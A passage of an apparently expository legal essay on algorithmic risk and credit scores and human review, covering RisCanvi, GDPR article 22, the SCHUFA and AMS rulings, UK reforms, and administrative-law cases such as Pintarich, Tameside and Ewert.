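Such a defence takes time, which the Polish clerks lacked. It is less clear that Catalan validators lack it. About 175,000 assessments over twelve years come to about 146 a year for each of a hundred validators, or roughly three a week, though validators may have other duties. The shortage may be greater at the earlier stage, where staff interview prisoners and answer the questions. Pueyo called the full version very costly to complete. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or the last one had expired. Validators therefore had no current rating to review for those prisoners.

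Reviewers also need authority to depart from the score, and the AI Act will require bodies that deploy these systems to choose overseers who have it. Formal permission is not enough if supervisors treat each departure as a fault. But unlimited discretion carries risks too. Gemma Galdón, the head of Eticas, told El País that without very clear instructions some users will trust the software and "simply validate" its output. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an algorithm ethics expert, said in the same article that people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject it when it conflicts with their prejudices.

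Martínez Garay and colleagues suggest that a low rating should make it easier for a prisoner to get a milder regime or release, but that a high one should not automatically lead to harsher treatment. Validators could then accept a low rating with little further checking, but would have to find other evidence before counting a high one against anyone. This suits the tool, because most of its high ratings for violence are wrong. Accepting low ratings would still miss some violent offenders, and the lower the base rate, the less a low rating adds to what staff could have assumed about any prisoner.

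### Planted errors and audits

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding invented files to their queue, some with a rating that contradicts the record, and counting how many of those ratings the reviewers correct. The invented files must never lead to a real decision, and the mistakes must be ones a careful reader could find, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else. If a prisoner rated high-risk stays out of trouble, that rating also counts as an error in the statistics, but no reviewer could have caught it.

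Planted errors may also be good training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process control system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the software's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still didn't check everything. The study was small and involved machinery, so a prison would need to run its own test.

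A reviewer who reads one file at a time cannot see some faults in a score. Dribia Data Research found that the short version of RisCanvi had not given a high rating to any of the prisoners who went on to break the terms of their sentence within six months. Such breaches followed only 0.58% of assessments, so a validator who handles 146 a year would expect to see about one a year and could work for years without noticing that none of these prisoners had received a high rating. The auditors also found that the documented threshold for this rating was 3.20, while the software used 0.97. The code was itself undocumented, and only one consultant at an outside contractor knew how to change it.

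Dribia Data Research recommended automatic reports on accuracy and bias at least every six months. Regular reports would expose faults like these much sooner than individual review could. But the audit tested the software's ratings and not what staff did with them, so it can't show whether the few changes staff made were corrections or new mistakes.

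## When does data-protection law treat the score as the decision?

A reviewer's involvement also affects which rules apply to a score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most decisions that software makes alone, but it doesn't cover decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. A job centre may therefore be breaking the law if its clerks approve every profile unread, but not if they use the same software and review the profiles carefully. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further and held that a score can itself be the decision, even when somebody else makes the final decision.

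### The three conditions of article 22

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) said in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a legal effect changes someone's rights or contracts, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. A refused loan fits better under "similarly significant" effects, because nobody has a right to a loan but going without one can matter a great deal.

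"Solely" is the hardest condition to apply. Europe's data-protection authorities rejected a literal reading of it in guidelines from 2017, which Rijo quotes. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so a company can't escape article 22 by having a clerk approve every score without thinking.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This matters because people often don't know that they were refused automatically.

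The prohibition on fully automated decisions has three exceptions. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In practice, public agencies need a law that authorises the decision. A benefits office, for example, can hardly rely on consent, because a claimant who needs the money isn't free to refuse.

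Each exception comes with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same three rights and also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her.

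### Police, prisons and courts

Most of the scores discussed so far would fall outside article 22 even in Europe. The GDPR doesn't apply when police, prosecutors or prisons process personal data to prevent or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. The Law Enforcement Directive, a separate law from 2016, covers that work, and each member state has to put it into its own statutes.

Article 11 of the directive requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions authorised by an EU or national law that provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A prison therefore can't avoid the ban by asking prisoners to sign a consent form. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data.

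The directive is weaker than the GDPR on explanations. Its right of access covers the data and why an authority uses them, but it doesn't include the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision. Only the preamble lists an explanation among the safeguards that states should provide.

Enforcement is also weaker, at least against courts. Both laws apply to courts, but data-protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, because that would threaten judges' independence. If a European judge jailed every defendant with a high score and never read the files, the authority could not fine the court or order it to stop. A defendant would have to appeal, or complain to any body the judiciary has set up to supervise itself.

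### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and shops. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete data she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

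The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ took it to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there saw a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, a person in OQ's position couldn't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the bank, which might have such a duty, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

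The CJEU closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as itself a decision, as long as the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient.

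On the older approach, a court would ask whether someone at the bank was involved in the refusal, to decide whether it was based "solely" on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, the automated decision was complete before the bank received it, and the bank's conduct mattered only to a different part of the test, as evidence of how much the score affected OQ, the loan applicant. Even when a loan officer has full authority to lend, the score can still be the decision if she almost never lends when the score is low.

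The judgment seems to set only one test for how much influence a score must have to count as the decision. Its English text uses two phrases, "draws strongly" and "determining role", and the second sounds more demanding. German was the language of the case, however, and the German text, which Austria's Supreme Administrative Court later quoted at length, uses *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisive", for both. The test is close to the question in *Loomis* of whether a score was the determinative factor.

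The evidence in *SCHUFA* doesn't prove that the scores influenced banks' decisions, because decisions can agree with a score without being influenced by it, as the Dane County trial showed. Some banks would have refused many of the same people anyway because of their income and debts. To measure influence, a court would need to know how often banks refuse similar applicants without a score, and few banks would have such figures. It was still reasonable to infer influence, since banks buy scores to use them. The same inference would be riskier for an agency that collects a lot of other evidence.

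### A bank, a benefits office and a parole board

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications with scores below its threshold. The score is almost certainly the decision if the bank refuses 97 of them, but probably isn't if the bank reads the applicants' payslips and lends to 40. The CJEU gave no percentage for the cases in between.

Regulators have begun to apply the test to other companies. In September 2025 the Austrian data-protection authority ruled against KSV1870, a credit agency whose score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically, as PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority barred the agency from calculating and passing on the customer's scores for automated decisions without the customer's consent.

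If a benefits office stops payments whenever a claim's fraud score is above a threshold, the score is the decision, even if an official signs every letter. If the score only moves a claim to the top of a pile, and an official reads the file and talks to the claimant before anything changes, the score probably isn't the decision. Being selected for a check may not be a significant effect, though repeated home visits could be. The legislature could authorise stopping payments automatically, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may permit, but the law would have to include the safeguards.

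For a parole board, article 11 of the directive replaces article 22 of the GDPR. The court in *SCHUFA* was interpreting the GDPR, so a prisoner would have to persuade a court to read the directive the same way. The wording is similar enough to give him a good chance. If a European country copied Louisiana's rule, under which a moderate risk rating rules out parole, the rating would plainly be the decision, because the board could not depart from it. The country would then need to give prisoners a right to human intervention, which Calvin Alexander did not have.

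Catalonia is a harder case. Its parole judges read RisCanvi's conclusions along with other evidence, so the answer would depend largely on how often they release someone with a high rating. The government could also point to the validators who check each rating, and a prisoner could answer that the validators accept nearly every one. If the prisoner won, treating the rating as the decision under *SCHUFA* could also allow a regulator to oversee it. A regulator can't supervise the judge, but the prison service that produces the rating isn't a court.

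### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

The most thorough test of these ideas concerned a tool that Austria never introduced nationwide. In 2016 the public employment service (AMS) began developing software to estimate a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The software used facts such as age group, gender, education, health problems, care duties and earlier jobs, then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and choose the final group themselves.

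The group affected what help people could get. Those in the middle group could get every kind of support. Those in the lowest group could get 90 to 95% of the measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

AMS planned to make the software compulsory for advisers from January 2021. The data-protection authority banned it in August 2020, arguing that it lacked a legal basis and that advisers with less time for each interview might simply adopt its results. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It held that article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the advisers made the final decisions here.

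The authority appealed, and the country's Supreme Administrative Court waited for *SCHUFA* before ruling. Two weeks after that judgment, the court overturned the lower court's decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). The fact that advisers made the final decision could not settle the matter, because the banks in *SCHUFA* had made the final decision too. The court said that instructions and training might show that advisers didn't rely exclusively on the software, but that the software's result could still be decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers were supposed to use the result or what else they would consider.

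The Verwaltungsgerichtshof extended *SCHUFA* by applying its test to an employment service that both calculated the score and decided what to do with it. No second company was involved, so there was no gap of the kind OQ had faced. The court also found nothing in the employment service's governing statute that would authorise automated decisions of this kind, so the tool's legality depended heavily on how much weight the advisers gave the score.

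In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service, this time on the right question. According to PPC Land, the court concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". An adviser always had to interview the jobseeker first. She was allowed, and sometimes required, to correct the software's result, and the software could not undo her correction. She could see why it had chosen a group and ask a colleague to check a doubtful result. Each office tracked how often advisers made changes, so that managers could step in if someone accepted every result.

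These arrangements are sensible, and several resemble the reforms that research on human review supports, but they describe how advisers were meant to behave. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat the software as decisive. This is weak evidence, because the regulator had stopped the system before it became compulsory. Polish clerks could also change a profile, but they hardly ever did. The best evidence would have been the offices' record of corrections after a year or two of normal use.

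Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted at the time that the data-protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. The result will make little difference to jobseekers. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete everything connected with the tool in autumn 2020, losing almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million, and that its head has said it won't revive the project.

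### Uber's deactivated drivers

Regulators have an easier task when nobody reviews the software's output. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Uber's software had suspended drivers automatically when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive, which made the effect significant. The case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. (The EDPB is the board on which the EU's data-protection authorities sit.)

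The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, the fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Uber told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped. Article 22 no longer applies to the suspensions if the new reviewers really examine each case, but it still applies if they approve whatever the software suggests. To prove that they do, a regulator would need evidence from inside Uber's review process, which is much harder than proving that no reviewer existed.

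### Explanations and trade secrets

*SCHUFA* established who must explain a decisive score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU addressed what the explanation must contain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 blog post, recounts that a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good.

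The court held that CK was entitled to know the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result in her case. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. Defendant A, whose score of 5 reached the county's threshold, could be told in one sentence that the score would have been 3 without the missed hearing. A could then check the missed hearing against court records and dispute it.

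A company can't cite trade secrets to refuse an answer. It has to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. An Austrian court applied this ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, Rijo writes. The complaint in that case dated from December 2018, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, so people can wait years for an answer.

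In another case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, a court in Bayreuth held in April 2025 that trade secrecy didn't excuse the agency from explaining which data had affected a score and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four similar cases on 21 October 2026.

Rijo (2026) explains in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the reasons are less favourable to it than the result. Whenever a score determined how a bank or shop treated a customer, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each kind of data, such as payment defaults or length of credit history, and how much each rating counted. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a trade secret. The judges also criticised six regional appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. They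 sent the cases back to a court in Dresden, which must examine the role of each score separately.

The judges doubted that the right to an explanation covers the "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Their doubt fits the logic of the 2023 ruling, because no bank uses that score. A consumer who asks about her credit may therefore receive a score that nobody has to explain, while the scores that affect her are sent to others.

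Eric Loomis, who faced six years in prison, also wanted to know how a company had weighed the facts about him. These rulings would have given him little help in Europe, because a criminal sentence falls under the Law Enforcement Directive. Its right of access is narrower, so a defendant is entitled to less explanation than a person who wants a phone contract.

### Britain's articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced article 22. Under articles 22A to 22D of the UK version, in force since 5 February 2026, an organisation may generally let software make significant decisions alone if it tells the people affected about the decision, lets them respond, and allows them to contest it and obtain human intervention. Automated decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted to a few situations, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

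A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically on ordinary legal grounds, such as its own legitimate interests, while an EU lender needs one of the three exceptions. Applicants have similar rights after a refusal in both places. The main loss for British applicants is that the lender no longer has to justify automating the decision, so their protection depends more on whether they use those rights.

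UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, drafted guidance on what this means and consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). According to the summary in *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the draft requires the reviewer to act while the decision can still change and to be able to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's limits and must take the relevant facts into account. This applies to every person's case, so spot checks don't count.

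This list is clearer than anything in article 22 itself, but it doesn't address how much time the reviewer has. A trained official with full authority and five minutes per file could nominally meet every item. The draft's definition of "decision" also includes a conclusion that may influence what someone later does about a person. A credit score seems to fit that definition, so British law may end up close to *SCHUFA*, even though British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's newer rulings.

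### The EU's proposed amendment

The EU may loosen article 22 as well, though by less. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to EU data laws, known as the data omnibus. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new version would instead state when an organisation may make them. The three exceptions would remain, and the CJEU already treats the article as a ban with exceptions, so the change of wording matters less than it seems.

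The more important change would let automation count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Currently, a loan applicant can argue that a bank doesn't need software to decide alone, because loan officers did the job for decades. The amendment would defeat that argument, but she would keep the right to human intervention and the right to contest a refusal. The change would make little difference to benefits claimants, because a benefits office doesn't decide under a contract.

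None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, after which the two will negotiate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, predicted in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the talks would take at least two to three years.

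### What people lose when a reviewer takes part

An organisation can avoid article 22 by having a competent person examine each case, which is largely what the article is meant to encourage. But once that person's involvement is meaningful, all the article's special safeguards stop applying, even if the score still had a good deal of influence on the decision.

| | Solely automated decision | Person meaningfully involved |
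|---|---|---|
| Needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent | Yes | No |
| GDPR right to human intervention | Yes, under the exceptions | No |
| GDPR right to contest the decision | Yes, under the exceptions | No |
| Right to an explanation of the logic | Yes | Usually no |
| Right to see and correct personal data | Yes | Yes |

The person may have protections outside the GDPR. National law often provides an appeal against an official's decision and requires the official to look into the facts, and the AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't require the decision to be "solely" automated. But as *When Is a Decision Automated* also observes, much of the protection under the GDPR depends on that one concept. A small difference in how an office works can therefore produce a large difference in rights.

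*SCHUFA* makes the cutoff less strict but doesn't remove it. It helps people when the score is decisive in nearly every case, but a score can decide some cases without having that much influence overall. Suppose a fraud score changes a benefits office's decision for 13 in every 100 claimants, about as often as the PSA changed the type of bail for one group of defendants in Dane County. Those 13 would probably have no right to learn how the score worked, because the office as a whole doesn't draw strongly on it.

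Even someone with a good claim may have trouble proving it. In Austria, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a customer's score was bad. In 2021 he asked the credit agency for information about his data, and a lower court ruled in his favour because the score could have been decisive. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling, holding that the right to an explanation requires an actual decision about the person, not just the possibility of one. A court must now establish what the company did with the score in 2019 before he can find out how it worked.

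## What must an official do before relying on a score?

When a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the special safeguards in the GDPR and in Britain's articles 22A to 22D no longer apply, but administrative law, which governs how officials may use their powers, still does. Most of its duties predate computers, and they apply whether an official relies on a score, a colleague's memo or her own reading of the file. Someone who thinks an official has breached one of these duties can ask a court for judicial review, in which the judge considers the lawfulness of the decision rather than its merits.

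By 2025, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in public administration. It worries that judges have examined too few of them. Much of the law on scores therefore has to come from older cases about ministers, councils and letters.

### A tax letter that nobody read

Judicial review usually requires a decision, and an Australian court has held that a computer-generated letter did not contain one.

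Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and an officer named Celantano discussed the request with both men. In December 2014, Celantano typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed nearly all the remaining interest.

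Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax. He had not decided whether to waive the interest, because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the tax office's letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against him because the official, Celantano, had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion.

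Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a human mental process precedes every decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have considered whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take it for a decision. He saw no difference between this letter and one that Celantano had dictated and then signed without noticing it was wrongly typed, which would have bound the office.

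Kerr's test is fairer to people who deal with the state, because they can read a letter but cannot know what an officer was thinking. But the test did not prevail, and Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Tax Institute, 2018).

Under the majority's test, if software turns a score into a refusal and no official thinks about the claim, the refusal may not count as a decision. That could help the claimant, because her claim would still be undecided and Australian law lets her challenge a failure to decide. But someone the software approved might find, as Pintarich did, that the agency could withdraw the approval. The majority accepted that a decision may not require a mental process in every context. Legislators can also settle the matter by statute, as Australia did when it let a computer program make certain decisions about business names.

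### Keeping the power and an open mind

Even an official who thinks about a claim may break the law by letting someone else decide it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected to this one, so the housing minister refused it. The High Court in London quashed (cancelled) the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. The housing minister could ask for his colleague's opinion but could not treat it as a veto.

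An official who refuses every claim that software flags is in much the same position. But the rule against handing over a power is harder to apply to software. Butler (2025) concludes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the rule faces "serious challenges" in accommodating algorithms. One difficulty is that a developer who chooses a tool's inputs partly decides thousands of cases without appearing in any of them. According to the summary of a talk Butler gave at the University of Cambridge, officials might sometimes be right to defer to developers' expertise. That is reasonable for calculating a probability, which few officials could check, but not for setting the threshold, which takes no statistical expertise.

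Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, is more sceptical. By default, public law makes a human responsible for using a statutory power, so Bateman thinks lawyers should doubt suggestions that such powers can be automated.

An official must also avoid making up her mind in advance, which lawyers call fettering her discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The government refused to give it an industrial equipment grant for them, under a rule that excluded any item costing less than £25. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. It said an authority handling many applications may adopt a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

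A benefits office may therefore have a threshold, but its officials must be willing to depart from it. Cordingley (2026), in *AI in local decision-making*, warns that calling a tool "advisory" will rarely be enough, because what matters is how officials use it. The clerks in Polish job centres, who changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, would have had trouble showing that they had kept an open mind. The rule restrains officials but not legislatures. Louisiana's parole board does not break this rule when it turns away a prisoner with a moderate risk rating, because the legislature removed its discretion to do anything else.

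The official must also consider what the statute makes relevant and ignore what it doesn't. In 1997 the House of Lords held that the home secretary had acted unlawfully when he set the minimum term for two boys who had murdered a toddler. One reason was that he had taken account of public petitions for a long sentence.

A score can bring an irrelevant fact into a decision without the official's knowledge. If a benefit depends only on income and address, the official may not refuse it because the claimant is foreign, but a fraud score that counts nationality could lead her to do so. The agency might argue that nationality is only evidence of whether the claimant told the truth about income, but that argument would allow any fact that correlates with fraud, and for nationality it would probably fail under discrimination law. The argument is stronger for a fact such as a false statement on an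 earlier claim.

### Finding out about the tool

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies on a score may need to find out about the tool as well as the person. The argument extends a duty to inquire that takes its name from *Tameside*, a case the House of Lords decided in 1976. (Samiul Huq is not the Huq who argued against a right to a human decision.)

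Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with schools open to all. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was a good one. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers. His order was therefore unlawful.

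Later judges have kept this duty narrow. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court said that it is mainly up to the authority to decide how much to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

Samiul Huq would apply the duty of inquiry to a tool's suitability and reliability whenever the tool materially influences a decision. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool.

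Samiul Huq's example, housing vulnerability, shows how suitability differs from reliability. English councils must find accommodation for certain homeless people, including those who are vulnerable for reasons such as old age or mental illness. To assess vulnerability, an officer must compare the applicant with an ordinary person who becomes homeless. Suppose a council buys a tool that predicts which applicants will be in hospital within a year. Even if its predictions are very accurate, the tool might be unsuitable, because a person can cope terribly with homelessness without going to hospital. A different tool might measure the right thing but be unreliable for people who have just left prison, because nobody has tested it on them. An officer who checked only the applicant's medical records would miss both faults.

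Applicants can ask for a review, in which an officer must reconsider the case independently. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* warns that handing much of this judgement to AI could undermine the safeguard. A reviewer who consulted the same score as the first officer would repeat any mistake in it.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks the existing standard may be too weak for AI and suggests closer review where a tool threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard is strong enough, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the less rational it is to know nothing about it.

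Craig's position seems stronger. A council that had read only the supplier's own accuracy report could argue that a reasonable council might have stopped there. The applicant would then have to prove that stopping was irrational, probably without having seen the report. Under closer review, the council would have to explain why the report was enough. Samiul Huq's version has the advantage that a judge could adopt it now without changing the law. Neither version should require every housing officer to test software. The council could test the tool once, test it again when the tool or the mix of applicants changes, and tell its officers the results.

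Equality law already requires some of this. In *Bridges* (2020), which Cordingley also discusses, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the duty on public bodies to consider equality, because the force had never tried to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse the force.

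### Tools untested on Indigenous prisoners

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) is the fullest ruling on an untested risk score. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools of the kind the prison service had used to assess him. One measured psychopathy, and the others estimated the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on people who were not Indigenous.

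The service used some of the results when it set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole. Although these results were only one factor in each decision, a statute required the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it used about an offender was as accurate as possible.

The court rejected the government's argument that this duty was only about keeping proper records. It also rejected the argument that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. If scores differ in how well they predict, the service must take steps to rely on those that predict strongly.

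Ewert could not show that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, and the lower appeal court ruled against him for this reason. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought cultural bias probably affected the tools to some degree, but couldn't say whether the effect was trivial or profound. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that Ewert only had to prove that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to avoid inaccuracy. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and had done no research on these tools, although research was feasible. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

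To keep using the five tools, the service had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might have to stop using them depending on what it found. The court noted that a biased tool could also underestimate risk, which would endanger the public.

This duty is much stronger than the remedy in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court also knew that nobody had completed a local validation study, but it responded by warning judges. The Canadian court put the burden on the body that deploys the tool, which can commission research, rather than on the person reading the score, who can't. The duty applied even though the scores only informed the decisions about Ewert.

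The ruling depends on an unusually demanding statute, though. Two judges dissented on this point. They read "information" in the statute as facts such as age and criminal record, and thought Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead. All nine judges rejected his constitutional claims. To show that the tools were arbitrary, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aims, and even a poor predictor usually has some connection.

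### Visa refusals and a spreadsheet

Five years later, a different Canadian court was much less interested in how a tool worked. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, applied for a permit to start a business in Canada installing lifts and escalators. A visa officer refused, partly because the business plan forecast profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas objected to the officer's use of software called Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence.

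In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown of the Federal Court of Canada accepted that AI had assembled the input but called its use "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision. He said a court should examine whether the decision is reasonable, and that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance". Visa applicants are also entitled to only limited procedural fairness, because they have no unqualified right to enter Canada.

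Chinook, a tool used in Canadian immigration decisions, may not be AI. According to Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the immigration department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the files and neither makes nor recommends decisions. They argue that *Haghshenas* doesn't make technology immune from challenge. An applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, such as the officer overlooking evidence.

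Some applicants have since won because officers gave poor reasons for refusing them. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, and the judge set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer doubted a student's career plan without answering her detailed explanation of it. The judge set that refusal aside too, but didn't find that Chinook had caused the error.

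Reviewing only the officer's reasons works when they show the mistake. Suppose a tool had flagged Haghshenas as likely to overstay. The officer might have read his business plan more sceptically because of the flag and still given the same reasons, much as Judge Horne said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score. A court that considered the tool irrelevant would not discover the flag's effect. In *Mehrara*, the judge cautioned that routinely deleting material generated by the software may not be best practice, particularly where it includes risk indicators. But according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology.

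### Scores that people could not check

People have a stronger claim to an explanation when the state takes away something they already have. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life for murder had a right to comment before the home secretary set their minimum terms. People can't comment usefully unless they know what they have to answer, so the prisoners were also entitled to the gist of what the judges had recommended. If the home secretary departed from that recommendation, he had to give them his reasons.

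The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS, the company that calculated them, kept its method secret, and the district did not check its work. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. Even a typing error could lead to a dismissal. The judge thought that SAS could keep its method secret, but that the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

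The Houston teachers also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, but they lost on that point. Ewert's constitutional claim failed for a similar reason. People who challenge a score under a constitution may therefore have a better chance arguing that they couldn't check it than arguing that it was a poor measure.

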